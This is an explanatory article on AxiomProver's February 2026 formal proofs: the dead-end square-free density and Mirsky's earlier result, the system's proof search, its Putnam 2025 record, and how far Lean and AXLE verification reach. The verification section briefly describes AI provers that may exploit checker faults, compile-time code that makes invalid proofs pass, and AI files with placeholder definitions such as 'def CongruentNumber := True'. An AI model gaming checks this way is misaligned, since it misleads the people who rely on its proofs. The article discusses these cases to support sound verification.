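In base 10, one subtraction is no longer enough. For a set $S$ of digits, let $Q_S(X)$ be the number of $N$ up to $X$ such that $N$ is square-free and so is $10N+d$ for every digit $d$ in $S$. To count dead ends, start with all square-free $N$ and subtract, for each digit, those that the digit extends. This subtracts a number twice if two digits extend it, so add those back, and continue in the same way. The result is the inclusion–exclusion formula

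$$\#\{\text{dead ends up to }X\}=\sum_S(-1)^{|S|}Q_S(X),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of digits in $S$, and the sum runs over all 1,024 sets of digits, including the empty one.

It remains to estimate each $Q_S(X)$. For a prime $p$, let $\nu_p(S)$ be the number of forbidden remainders modulo $p^2$, meaning those for which $p^2$ divides $N$ or some $10N+d$ with $d$ in $S$. With $S=\{1,3\}$ and $p=7$, the forbidden remainders modulo 49 are 0, 44 and 34, since $10\cdot44+1=441=9\cdot49$ and $10\cdot34+3=343=7\cdot49$. So $\nu_7(S)=3$. From 7 upwards, each nonzero digit in $S$ forbids one remainder of its own, and the digit 0 adds nothing because $p^2$ divides $10N$ only if it divides $N$. The primes 2, 3 and 5 need separate counts. Multiplying the allowed shares gives the expected density

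$$C(S)=\prod_p\Big(1-\frac{\nu_p(S)}{p^2}\Big).$$

The Chinese remainder theorem justifies this multiplication for finitely many primes, but the product includes all of them. The proof therefore splits the primes at a number $z$ of about $\sqrt{\log X}$. For primes up to $z$, the pattern of allowed remainders repeats with a period equal to the product of their squares. This period is tiny compared with $X$, so complete periods cover almost all of the range, and the count is nearly exact.

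For a prime above $z$, a simple upper bound will do. Its square divides at most about $X/p^2$ of the values of $N$ up to $X$, and likewise for each $10N+d$. Adding $1/p^2$ over all primes above $z$ gives less than $1/z$, so these primes affect at most a constant times $X/z$ of the numbers. (The rounding errors add only about $\sqrt X$.) Hence

$$Q_S(X)=C(S)\,X+O\Big(\frac{X}{\sqrt{\log X}}\Big),$$

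where the last term stands for an error of at most a constant times $X/\sqrt{\log X}$. Relative to $X$ this error shrinks to zero, and there are only 1,024 sets, so the density of dead ends exists and equals

$$c_{\text{dead}}=\sum_S(-1)^{|S|}C(S).$$

Computing the sum requires knowing each product to well over nine decimal places, because the first term is $6/\pi^2$ and the terms cancel until only about one billionth is left. The factors for primes from 7 upwards depend only on the number of nonzero digits in $S$, so the 1,024 sets share ten infinite products. Each set then multiplies one of these by its own factors for 2, 3 and 5.

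The same argument works for other bases $b$, except that the primes needing separate treatment are those that divide $b$ and those whose squares are at most $b$.

### Leon Mirsky's papers

After the paper appeared, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told its authors that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. They had relied on the 2024 paper by Miller's group, which does not include Mirsky among its twelve references. On 6 February Chen and colleagues still presented the files without mentioning Mirsky, but they later added a notice that credits both him and Soundararajan.

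Mirsky was working on a more general problem than digit walks. Peneva and Todorova (2025), in *On a Diophantine Inequality with Primes Yielding Square-Free Sums with Given Numbers*, trace it to S. S. Pillai. In 1936 Pillai found how often the numbers $n+a_1,\dots,n+a_s$ are all square-free for fixed $a_1,\dots,a_s$. Mirsky extended this to $r$-free numbers, which no $r$-th power of a prime divides. For square-free numbers the density is

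$$\prod_p\Big(1-\frac{\nu(p^2)}{p^2}\Big),$$

where $\nu(p^2)$ is the number of different remainders that $a_1,\dots,a_s$ leave modulo $p^2$. This has the same form as $C(S)$. Replacing $n+a$ by $10N+d$ changes which remainders are forbidden, but the method of counting them stays the same.

Mirsky's *On the Frequency of Pairs of Square-Free Numbers with a Given Difference*, submitted in 1948, covers pairs and cites both his 1947 note and Pillai. For a difference of 1, the density of such pairs is $\prod_p(1-2/p^2)$, about 0.323. The term subtracted in the base 2 calculation above is exactly half of this density.

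He also considered patterns in which some numbers are square-free and others are not, as in a dead end. Jiang (2026), in *The density of long runs of non-r-free integers*, credits him with a 1949 theorem that, for a given $h$, a density exists for the $n$ such that $n$ and $n+h$ are $r$-free but none of the numbers between them is.

The older estimates are also sharper. Pillai's error was at most of order $X/\log X$, and Peneva and Todorova give Mirsky's as roughly $X^{2/3}$ for square-free numbers, while the February paper has $X/\sqrt{\log X}$. The difference matters for counting dead ends in an actual range, though it does not affect the density. The density is so small that, if the unspecified constant is 1, the February error bound is larger than the main term until $X$ has more than $10^{17}$ digits. With an error of $X^{2/3}$ and the same constant, 27 digits would be enough.

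Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, including Miller, call Mirsky's work "seemingly-forgotten" in *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (2026). Specialists in square-free numbers had not forgotten it, though people who study digit walks may have. Peneva and Todorova discussed Mirsky's formula in their introduction in March 2025, eleven months before the Axiom paper. A search for simultaneous square-free values, rather than for digit walks, would have had a good chance of finding it. Other AI systems have rediscovered published results in much the same way.

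The formal proof is still valid, and AxiomProver also had to find the formula, which is harder than proving one someone else has supplied. Its input described the problem for all bases without giving the answer, and Chen and colleagues list the answer in the statement file as something the system computed. But the method was standard and closely related formulas had been in print for decades, so the result is weak evidence that the system can discover new mathematics.

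### The endless walk

The conjecture that motivated the 2024 paper is a different problem, which neither Mirsky nor AxiomProver solved. Miller and colleagues proved that an endless walk exists if one may append any number of digits at each step, even when every number must be prime (all primes are square-free). The hard case is appending only one digit at a time.

Because each number has at most ten extensions, an endless walk from a one-digit number exists exactly when such walks can reach every length. The numbers they reach are those that stay square-free as one removes digits from the right. Miller and colleagues counted them by length:

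| Digits | Numbers reached from a one-digit start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 251 |
| 4 | 1,601 |
| 5 | 10,143 |
| 6 | 64,166 |
| 7 | 405,938 |
| 8 | 2,568,499 |

Each extra digit multiplies the count by about 6.3. The count seems extremely unlikely ever to fall to zero, and the actual rarity of dead ends makes this look even less likely than it did under the independence model.

Still, the density alone does not rule out that every number on the walks at some length is a dead end. The number of integers grows tenfold with each added digit, so the numbers on the walks make up a shrinking share. If their growth rate stays at 6.3, dead ends outnumber them from about 45 digits onwards. A proof that the walks continue would have to show that dead ends do not concentrate on the walks, or construct one endless walk.

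The conjecture seems to have remained open through October 2026. Mosahab and colleagues review earlier work on digit walks and mention the square-free density result, but they report no proof of an endless square-free walk. Their own theorems show that no endless walk exists in sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers if the number of digits appended at each step is limited.

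## How does AxiomProver get from a statement to a proof?

Axiom has published AxiomProver's inputs and outputs for the four February results, but much less about how the system produced the proofs. The shortest description of the system is on the package page for its solutions to the 2025 Putnam exam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. That page, Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, calls it an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". "Multi-agent" means that several AI processes work on a problem, usually with different jobs, and "ensemble" means that the system combines more than one model.

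Axiom's post about the exam, *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), announced a technical report in January, but none of the four February papers cites one. Most other details come from interviews with Carina Hong, Axiom's founder and chief executive. These interviews cover the general design rather than the February runs, and some took place months later, when the system may have changed.

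### Models trained on Lean

The fullest account of the models is second-hand. According to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), Axiom starts from existing models, preferably open-source ones that can already handle code and ordinary language. It trains them further on mathematics and Lean, then applies reinforcement learning. The account is dated 2025, but its contents closely match a mid-2026 podcast interview with Hong, Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026). Its finer details may be unreliable, since it also garbles some names (the benchmark Verina becomes "Code Murina").

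In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. With Lean, the checker tests whether each proof is valid, so nobody has to grade the proofs, and a convincing but wrong argument isn't rewarded. As Latent Space points out, the proofs that pass can also become new training examples.

Axiom needs such examples because there is so little Lean code to learn from. Hong told Thought Economics that there is orders of magnitude less Lean code than Python code, and that leading general-purpose models were therefore very poor at translating mathematics into Lean. ZenML reports that Axiom has built a very large database of Lean proofs, many of them machine-generated.

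This training signal covers proofs but not the translation of statements, because Lean cannot check whether a translation matches the original meaning. Known examples can catch some errors. For instance, a Lean definition of Fel's $K_0$ is wrong if it does not give 7.5 for the semigroup $\langle3,5\rangle$. But a definition can pass a few such tests and still be wrong in other cases. ZenML describes translating statements as harder than translating proofs.

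Hong has also described parts of the system that were still only planned. TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025) mentions a loop in which the system would pose its own conjectures and then try to prove them. People posed all four February problems, so the results are not evidence that such a loop works.

### From an outline to a proof

Hong discussed the search for proofs in *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by Madrona, one of Axiom's investors. AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps and spends more effort on the promising ones. Hong considered this expensive for a startup and doubted that it was the only way. She pointed to Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method in which a model writes a proof in ordinary language, turns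 it into a Lean outline with gaps, and fills the gaps. She did not say that Axiom avoids tree search altogether.

With the earlier definition of `odd`, an outline for the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd could look like this:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : odd n) : odd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have key : n * n = 2 * (2 * k * k + 2 * k) + 1 := sorry
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, key⟩
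```

The `obtain` line uses the assumption that $n$ is odd to get a number $k$ with $n=2k+1$. The `have` line states an intermediate claim, `key`, and leaves its proof open with `sorry`. Lean already accepts the last line, which derives the theorem from `key`, so only `key` remains to be proved. If that were still too hard, `key` could get its own outline.

According to ZenML, AxiomProver splits goals recursively in this way and learns to backtrack, or abandon a split that doesn't lead to a proof. ZenML also reports that the trees of goals have grown from 40 nodes to 4,000.

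The finished proofs fit this description. For Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math says the system planned a set of supporting lemmas about series expansions, products and coefficients, then chained them together. The twelve Putnam proofs each contain between 11 and 78 theorems.

Putnam problem A2 shows what such a piece looks like. The problem is to find the two constant multiples of $x(\pi-x)$ that enclose $\sin x$ most tightly between $x=0$ and $x=\pi$. The upper bound is

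$$\sin x\le\frac4{\pi^2}\,x(\pi-x).$$

Substituting $x=\pi/2+u$ turns the inequality into $\cos u\le1-4u^2/\pi^2$, which AxiomProver proved for $0\le u\le\pi/2$ as a separate lemma. According to Axiom, this was the heaviest part of the Lean proof, although the inequality looks obvious on a graph.

However, a finished file contains only the lemmas the system kept, so it does not show how many other plans the system tried. It also does not show whether one model or several wrote the parts, because a single model would also break a long proof into lemmas.

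### What happens when Lean rejects an attempt

Axiom has said little about how its agents use Lean's error messages. Similar published systems show how this can work, although AxiomProver may do it differently.

One of them has three types of agent, which *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) calls planners, workers and verifiers. A single planner maintains the overall plan and a record of progress, and assigns pieces of the mathematics to workers, which attempt them in parallel. A verifier independently reviews each worker's contribution. The planner then revises the plan and the cycle repeats.

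*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a model that reasons in ordinary language with one that specializes in Lean proofs. It feeds Lean's responses back to the models and generates auxiliary lemmas, which can help it find a strategy for the main theorem. Using only small language models, it solved 86.1% of MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems.

The core of such systems is a cycle of proposing a proof, compiling it, reading the errors and revising. For example, if a model offers `⟨2, by decide⟩` as a proof that 3 is odd, the error message shows which part failed, so the next attempt can replace 2 with 1 and keep the rest.

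In a research proof, the error might be a wrong name for a Mathlib theorem or a missing proof that some denominator is not zero. These can be fixed without changing the plan. But if the model keeps failing to prove an intermediate claim, the claim may be false, and then the plan has to change. Once the file compiles, a reviewer can look for problems that compiling does not rule out, such as a leftover `sorry` or an altered statement.

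Axiom has built tools for some of this work, including programs in its Axiom Lean Engine (AXLE) that can repair certain kinds of broken Lean code. ZenML describes using these programs as cheaper than asking a language model to make the repairs. AxiomProver probably uses tools like these, but ZenML does not say whether it did in the February runs.

AxiomProver is a different system from the similarly named Ax-Prover, which another group built. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a multi-agent prover that gives general-purpose language models a set of Lean tools and can work alone or with human experts.

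### The files for the four runs

The inputs for the February results were short. Each included a file called `.environment`, whose only line, `lean-4.26.0`, told AxiomProver which version of Lean to use. The other files were:

| Result | Problem text | Separate task file |
|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, with the conjecture and the definitions it needs | `task.md`: "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." |
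| Dead-end density result | `dead-ends.tex`, with the problem for every base but not the answer | `task.md`: "Read dead-ends.tex." |
| Partial regularity theorem | `problem.tex`, with the theorem to prove | None |
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | `task.md`, with the identity $N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n)$ | None |

In all four cases, AxiomProver returned a statement file and a proof file. The authors describe the runs as autonomous. For Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math said that once the run started, nobody gave hints, added lemmas by hand or patched the Lean proof.

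The work on the Chen–Gendron conjecture had two phases, and the files in the table come from the second. In the first phase, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver only the conjecture, with no reference to Chen and Gendron's paper, the geometry behind it or possible methods. AxiomProver returned the connection with Jacobi symbols and the reduction to the sums $F_k$. In the second phase, they asked it to prove the remaining identity in Lean.

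The new idea therefore came from the first phase. The paper describes that phase's input and result, but the published files cover only the second phase, which dealt with the routine part of the proof.

The dead-ends task asked for an unknown quantity, whereas the input in the other three Lean runs already contained the claim to be proved. Chen and colleagues told AxiomProver to determine the density of dead ends in base $b$ and to prove the answer correct. A Lean theorem about the density has to include its value, so AxiomProver had to find the formula before it could finish the statement file.

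The work on partially regular primes shows that the system can prove the same theorem in different ways. In the main run, it derived the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which gives the exact denominators of the Bernoulli numbers. According to Chen and colleagues, in the separate experiment that produced the constant 10, it proved only the upper bound on the denominators that the argument needs, instead of the full von Staudt–Clausen theorem.

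It is worth checking the input files before crediting AxiomProver with a discovery, because they may already contain the proofs. In April, the input for a later paper, *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, included a draft of the paper with its proofs, so the run mainly tested whether the system could turn known mathematics into Lean. In July, the input for *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) was a single file stating three theorems without proofs, so AxiomProver also had to find the arguments.

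### The Putnam 2025 results

The best public record of how much work AxiomProver needs comes from the Putnam exam on 6 December 2025. An official proctor gave Axiom the problems for each of the exam's two parts after that part had begun. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and the other 4 over the following days.

Axiom Math lists the minutes, the tokens and the size of the proof for every problem. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. The twelve problems took about 105 million of them altogether. Three examples show how much the effort varied:

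| Problem | Solved during the exam? | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Yes | 107 | 8 million | 960 |
| A5 | No | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| A6 | No | 259 | 16 million | 588 |

Problem A4 is to find the smallest $k$ for which 2,025 $k \times k$ matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. (Matrices $A$ and $B$ commute if $AB=BA$.) Axiom's mathematicians suspected that $k=3$ was enough, but they had constructions only for circles of up to ten matrices.

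AxiomProver used matrices that project three-dimensional space onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are the same or perpendicular, so it is enough to find 2,025 different lines where only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof shows that these lines exist.

A5 asks which pattern of rises and falls occurs in the most orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. The mathematicians and the system had the same idea. Axiom says a couple of paragraphs of English are enough to sketch the argument, but the Lean version was the longest of the twelve proofs.

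Almost no one at the company could solve A6. The problem defines a sequence by $b_0=0$ and $b_{n+1}=2b_n^2+b_n+1$, which gives 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776, …. The task is to prove that, for every $k\ge1$, the highest power of 2 dividing $b_{2^{k+1}}-2b_{2^k}$ is $2^{2k+2}$. For $k=1$ the difference is $2776-8=2768=16\cdot173$, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32. One of the mathematicians had the right approach, using power series, but could not complete it. AxiomProver completed it with a long, clumsy calculation.

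The length of a finished proof is a poor guide to the effort it took to produce. The proof of A6 is less than a third as long as that of A5, but AxiomProver used almost twice as many tokens to find it.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Axiom's post ranks A6 second in token use, but the package page ranks it third, behind B5 and B6. The page also lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, and counts both as solved during the exam. The B problems belong to the second half of the Putnam, which lasts three hours, so these cannot be minutes elapsed on exam day. They may be the combined time of several agents working in parallel, or come from a later run.

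Madrona and ZenML both give AxiomProver's score as 120 out of 120, ahead of the best student's 110, but this includes four problems that it solved after the students had to stop. At ten points per problem, the eight it solved during the exam would be worth 80. In her interview with Thought Economics, Hong gave the score as 90, which would mean nine problems. Latent Space notes that nobody knows how people or other AI systems would have done with more time.

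AxiomProver's result on B1 also surprised the company, because B1 is a geometry problem, about circles through points of the same colour, and AxiomProver has no special engine for geometry. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a Lean forum discussion started by Zhao (2026), Joseph Myers wrote that solving geometry problems without such an engine could be a useful measure of how general a system's methods are. He added that this kind of geometry is still closer to the core of Mathlib than much advanced mathematics, so success there does not guarantee success in areas further from that core.

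Myers also wanted AI systems to make many independent attempts at each problem, to measure how often each approach turns up and how long it takes. Axiom published only one solution per problem, so the published record shows the resources used for twelve successes but not the success rate.

### What Axiom did not disclose

The four February papers contain no figures like those for the Putnam. They omit the names of the models, the number of agents, the running times, the token counts, the hardware and the number of attempts. A proof found on the first run would suggest a far more reliable system than one found on the hundredth, but the published files would look the same in either case.

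The papers also do not say whether AxiomProver could search the web or the mathematical literature during a run. This would be especially useful to know for the dead-end density result, because of Mirsky's earlier work.

The available evidence allows only rough guesses about how much effort a proof takes AxiomProver. The proof file for the partial regularity theorem is 1.7 times as long as the longest Putnam proof, but length is a poor measure of effort. Hong told Madrona about a professor in Germany who emails problems at 10 a.m. and gets complete Lean proofs back by 2 p.m. This suggests that some research problems take the system only a few hours, but she gave no failure rate.

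## What exactly did Lean check?

Axiom has published the statement file and the proof file for each of the four results, so anyone can see what the formal proofs cover. For three of the results, Lean checked the paper's main theorem. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, it checked only one identity used in the proof, not the conjecture itself.

### How far each formal proof reaches

| Result | What AxiomProver proved in Lean | What lies outside the formal proof |
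|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | The formula for $K_p$, for every numerical semigroup and every $p$ | The standard theorem that links the Hilbert numerator to syzygies |
| Partial regularity theorem | The bound on the number of exceptional primes | All consequences for class groups and other objects |
| Dead-end density result | The formula for the density, in every base | The decimal values, such as $1.317\times10^{-9}$ |
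| Chen–Gendron conjecture | The identity $N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n)$ | The parity of $F_k$, the conjecture itself and its uses in geometry |

The consequences of partial regularity depend on cited theorems, some of them much deeper than the result checked in Lean. For example, Chen and colleagues draw conclusions about p-adic L-functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, and about the K-groups of the integers, a family of groups from algebra. A mistake in a cited theorem would affect these conclusions but not the bound itself.

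For the dead ends, the input required only the density, so any error that becomes negligible compared with $X$ was acceptable. The paper's theorem limits the error more precisely, to a constant times $X/\sqrt{\log X}$. A reader who wants to rely on that limit can check whether the statement file includes it. Chen and colleagues calculated the decimal values separately from the formula and found that the density falls from about 4% in base 2 to about 3 in a million in base 7.

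In the proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture, the link to Jacobi symbols rests on a written argument and two classical lemmas. Chen and colleagues say that formalizing these lemmas would have taken more work, and that they wanted to test "the discovery of novel proofs, not library building". In the run on partially regular primes, by contrast, AxiomProver reproved a classical theorem that it could not cite.

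Lean has not verified the conjecture, but the gap is only a small reason to doubt it. The written argument is about a page long, and its conclusion agrees with Chen and Gendron's calculations for every $k$ up to 21.

Chen and colleagues disclosed this in their February version. Its abstract limits the formalization to "the combinatorial identity", and a comment at the end names the lemma they left out. The July version keeps the comment. It also describes the checks on the proof file and prints the Lean statement of the identity, so that readers can see how little it covers.

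### Reading a statement file

The identity is short enough to show what reading a statement file involves. One way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
def F (k a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2), (a * i + (k - 1) / 2) / k

def N (k n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2) ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2)).filter
    fun b => (k + 1) / 2 ≤ b.1 + b.2 ∧ b.2 ≡ n * b.1 [MOD k]).card

theorem pair_count (k n : ℕ) (hk : Odd k)
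    (_h₁ : n.Coprime k) (_h₂ : (n + 1).Coprime k) :
    (N k n : ℤ) = F k (n + 1) - F k n := sorry
```

`Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2)` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to $(k-1)/2$. The definition of `N` uses `card` to count the pairs from this set that satisfy the two conditions after `fun b =>`. A reader has to compare this with the definition in the paper, including details such as whether the sum must be at least $(k+1)/2$ or strictly greater.

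The sum in the paper consists of fractions rounded down, but the definition of `F` has no symbol for rounding. The definition is still correct because it uses natural numbers (`ℕ`), and Lean rounds down when it divides them. With real numbers, the fractions in the same formula would not be rounded.

In the last line, `ℤ` makes the equation one between integers. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so an equation between natural numbers could hold for that reason alone. That would not happen here, because $F_k(n+1)$ is never smaller than $F_k(n)$, but with integers the reader doesn't have to check this. AxiomProver's statement handles division and subtraction in the same way.

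The two hypotheses with underscores state that $n$ and $n+1$ are coprime to $k$. Chen and colleagues included them in the input, but AxiomProver's proof never uses them, as the underscores indicate. The proof therefore establishes a slightly stronger identity, which holds for every $n$. Readers can confirm this by deleting both hypotheses and recompiling the file.

The definitions can also be tested on small cases. The command `#eval N 7 3` returns 2, which matches the earlier table. Chen and colleagues wrote a short Python program that tests the identity for small numbers, but did not give it to AxiomProver.

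### Checking the proof file

The proof file must also prove what the statement file left open. Axiom's tool for checking this is *verify_proof*, part of AXLE, its online service for working with Lean. According to the tool's documentation, every theorem in the statement file must appear in the proof file with the same statement, and every definition must have the same value. This prevents a proof file from redefining both `N` and `F` as 0 and then proving that $0=0-0$.

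By default, AXLE also rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or depends on an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty.

These defaults matter because a user can change the settings to let named theorems contain `sorry`. Anyone can repeat the check on the February files by choosing Lean 4.26.0 and pasting in both files.

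Problems that ask for an unknown answer need more care. In AXLE, the statement file can leave the answer open, and the proof file can fill in anything that makes the theorem true. Axiom Math warns that it is easy to find an answer that satisfies the theorem trivially. For the dead ends, one could define the answer as "the limit of the proportion of dead ends". Proving the theorem would then show only that the limit exists. AxiomProver gave a real answer, a finite sum of products over the primes that one can calculate, but a person has to judge whether an answer is trivial.

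Another weakness of AXLE is that it trusts the Lean environment in which it runs, which Axiom admits and does not expect to fix. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a cleverly written one can make an invalid proof look valid. Axiom recommends using other tools as well when checking untrusted code.

### What an outside check would add

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks and explains when each is necessary. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from "malicious" ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is sensible even if nobody intends to cheat, because a system that learns from whatever passes the checker may also learn to exploit the checker's faults.

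The next check after the list of axioms is lean4checker, which runs the compiled proofs through the kernel again. This exposes theorems that a program has added without a kernel check. The strictest check is comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, exports it, runs it through the kernel outside that environment, and compares the result with a trusted statement file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, comparator can also use nanoda as a second kernel.

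The February runs had no trusted statement file, since AxiomProver wrote both files. An outside mathematician could write one independently, or at least read AxiomProver's version line by line.

Later projects have separated writing the statements from proving them. In *Formalized q-series* (2026), people wrote some of the statement files and AxiomProver supplied the matching proofs. The statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) come entirely from people outside Axiom. By 2 October, AxiomProver had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the dataset's 50 theorems, more than any other system listed.

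*Lean Pool*, an outside archive, has checked the February proofs of Fel's conjecture and the dead-end density result. It rebuilds each project with a recent version of Lean and rejects any that contain `sorry`, add axioms or bypass the usual checks. Rebuilding does catch failures, since 97 of the archive's 191 projects stopped compiling and needed repairs when it moved to Lean 4.34.0.

This is good evidence that the two proofs compile and are complete, but weaker evidence that their formal statements match their descriptions. Lean Pool used a language model to review that match, and nobody has independently measured how accurate the reviews were. When the model reviewed the same submission more than once, it reached the same verdict in only 37 of 69 comparisons, although some submissions had changed between reviews.

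Nobody seems to have published a comparable outside check of the other two proofs. Zhao noted that Axiom claimed to have used SafeVerify, a checker it had not developed, for its earlier Putnam solutions.

### What the proofs look like

The 3,500 lines of the partial regularity proof correspond to only a few pages in the paper. Besides the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which the paper simply cites, they contain many steps that a mathematician would not write down. The written proof, for instance, treats $\log(2k)$ as positive without comment. In Lean, this could look as follows:

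```lean
example (k : ℕ) (hk : 1 ≤ k) : 0 < Real.log (2 * (k : ℝ)) := by
  have h : (1 : ℝ) ≤ (k : ℝ) := by exact_mod_cast hk
  exact Real.log_pos (by linarith)
```

The logarithm is a function on real numbers, but $k$ is a natural number, and Lean treats the natural number 3 and the real number 3 as different objects. The second line therefore restates $k\ge1$ as a fact about real numbers. The third uses a Mathlib theorem that the logarithm of any number above 1 is positive, and the tactic `linarith` proves that $2k$ is above 1.

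Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver's proofs do not at first glance resemble the ones in their paper. Lean proofs spell out every conversion and special case, and often follow whatever route Mathlib's theorems make convenient, even if another route would explain more. To write the paper, Chen and colleagues had to work out the underlying ideas from the code and present them in a form that people can follow.

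The written proofs are therefore not translations of the Lean files, and Lean has not checked them. A theorem can still be correct if its written proof contains a mistake, as with the misprinted denominator in the paper on Fel's conjecture. A reader who follows the written proof also has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on software.

### What no checker tests

The greatest remaining risk for a formal proof is that its definitions or statements don't mean what they should. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes five ways in which AI-written Lean files compiled without containing the intended theorem. One file had the line `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers, but this definition doesn't mention triangles. After the developers added a test to catch such placeholders, the system produced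 a correct definition but left out the theorem.

Errors of this kind are common even when people write the statements. For the *Annals* dataset, people formalized 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations, and the team corrected them before release. Another 7 theorems were false as published because the paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* also reports that by October 2026, FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections to the meaning of its statements.

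Automated tests of meaning help, but they are not reliable enough to replace a careful reader:

- *Sage* (2026) compared an automated judge with the majority view of three people who know Lean. They agreed on 71.1% of 45 formalizations, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult to judge.
- *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied 227 textbook statements. Its two-stage review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed, and the human majority had itself accepted at least three unfaithful formalizations.
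- *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that language models catch most errors but also raise many false alarms, so people still have to make the final decision.

These figures are not error rates for AxiomProver, and there are reasons to expect fewer problems in the February files. There are only four main statements, and mathematicians studied the Lean files closely enough to write papers from them. Three of the four statements use mostly elementary notions, such as primes, remainders and square-free numbers. The statement of Fel's conjecture deserves the closest reading because it uses the most definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem.

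Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new, as the dead-end density result showed, or whether it is important. In the forum discussion that Nguyễn started, Thomas Browning called the announcement about Fel's conjecture "slightly overhyped". He was referring to the conjecture's importance, which a formal proof does not establish.

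## What did the mathematicians do, and what did the system do?

People chose the four problems, wrote them out for AxiomProver, turned its output into papers and checked whether the results were new. AxiomProver found the proofs and wrote the Lean files. For the problem about dead ends, it also had to find the answer. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, people intervened halfway through.

### Choosing the problems

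The Chen–Gendron conjecture came from outside the company. Dawei Chen, a mathematician at Boston College, told Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, about it at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026. Chen and colleagues had a paper about a month later. Much of the human work had been done five years earlier, when Chen and Gendron reduced a question about surfaces to one about pairs of whole numbers. The reduced question takes only a few lines to state and involves no geometry.

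Axiom Math chose Fel's conjecture because it wanted an open problem close enough to existing theory that "a clean closed-form answer ought to exist", and one that Mathlib could already support. Ono knew the subject well, since he, Tewodros Amdeberhan and Fel had written the 2025 paper on the polynomials $T_n$.

Chen and colleagues also chose the dead-end problem because they believed it was within reach of Mathlib. They wrote the claim for the partial regularity theorem themselves, so they could choose one they expected standard methods to prove. All four problems were therefore more promising than a typical open question.

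### Writing the statement

AxiomProver needs a self-contained statement, and the wording can give away part of the solution. The input for Fel's conjecture defined every object in the formula, including the $T_n$. Fel had defined these polynomials by alternating sums, but the paper uses the generating function $A(t)$, built from the terms $e^{d_it}$. Anyone who starts from $A(t)$ is already close to the main idea of the proof, the substitution $z=e^t$. Axiom Math describes this part of the input only as "the defining properties" of the $T_n$, so it is worth checking the published file before crediting the system with the idea.

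The input for the partial regularity theorem also contained a hint. It gave the length of the stretch, about $\sqrt X/(\log X)^\alpha$, and the bound on the exceptions, a constant times $X/(\log X)^{2\alpha}$. The second expression is the square of the first, so a specialist could guess that the proof counts the prime factors of a product of numerators. AxiomProver still had to prove the bound, but it did not have to work out how strong a result the method could give.

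People also decide what the system may assume. In March, AxiomProver's input for *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) included instructions to assume the abc conjecture (a famous claim about sums of whole numbers) and a proposition from an earlier paper. In the main run on partially regular primes, AxiomProver had to produce the entire proof.

### What "autonomous" covers

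Axiom's papers call a run autonomous if nobody intervenes between the input files and the output files. Axiom Math used the heading "Zero human involvement" for the run on Fel's conjecture, but the text under it covers only what happened after the run started. A later paper, *Reciprocals of partition polynomials* (Chen, Ono and Zhang, 2026), defines "autonomous" more carefully, to mean that AxiomProver produced both output files "without further mathematical intervention in the proof script".

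Under these definitions, someone could read a failed attempt, reword the problem and start again, and the new run would still count as autonomous. There is no sign that this happened in February, but the papers do not rule it out.

| Result | What people supplied | What AxiomProver found | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | The formula and all definitions | The proof | Worked examples and historical background |
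| Partial regularity theorem | The exact theorem | The proof and, in a separate experiment, the constant 10 | Consequences for class groups and other objects |
| Dead-end density result | The question, for every base | The formula and its proof | Decimal values and the comparison with the independence model |
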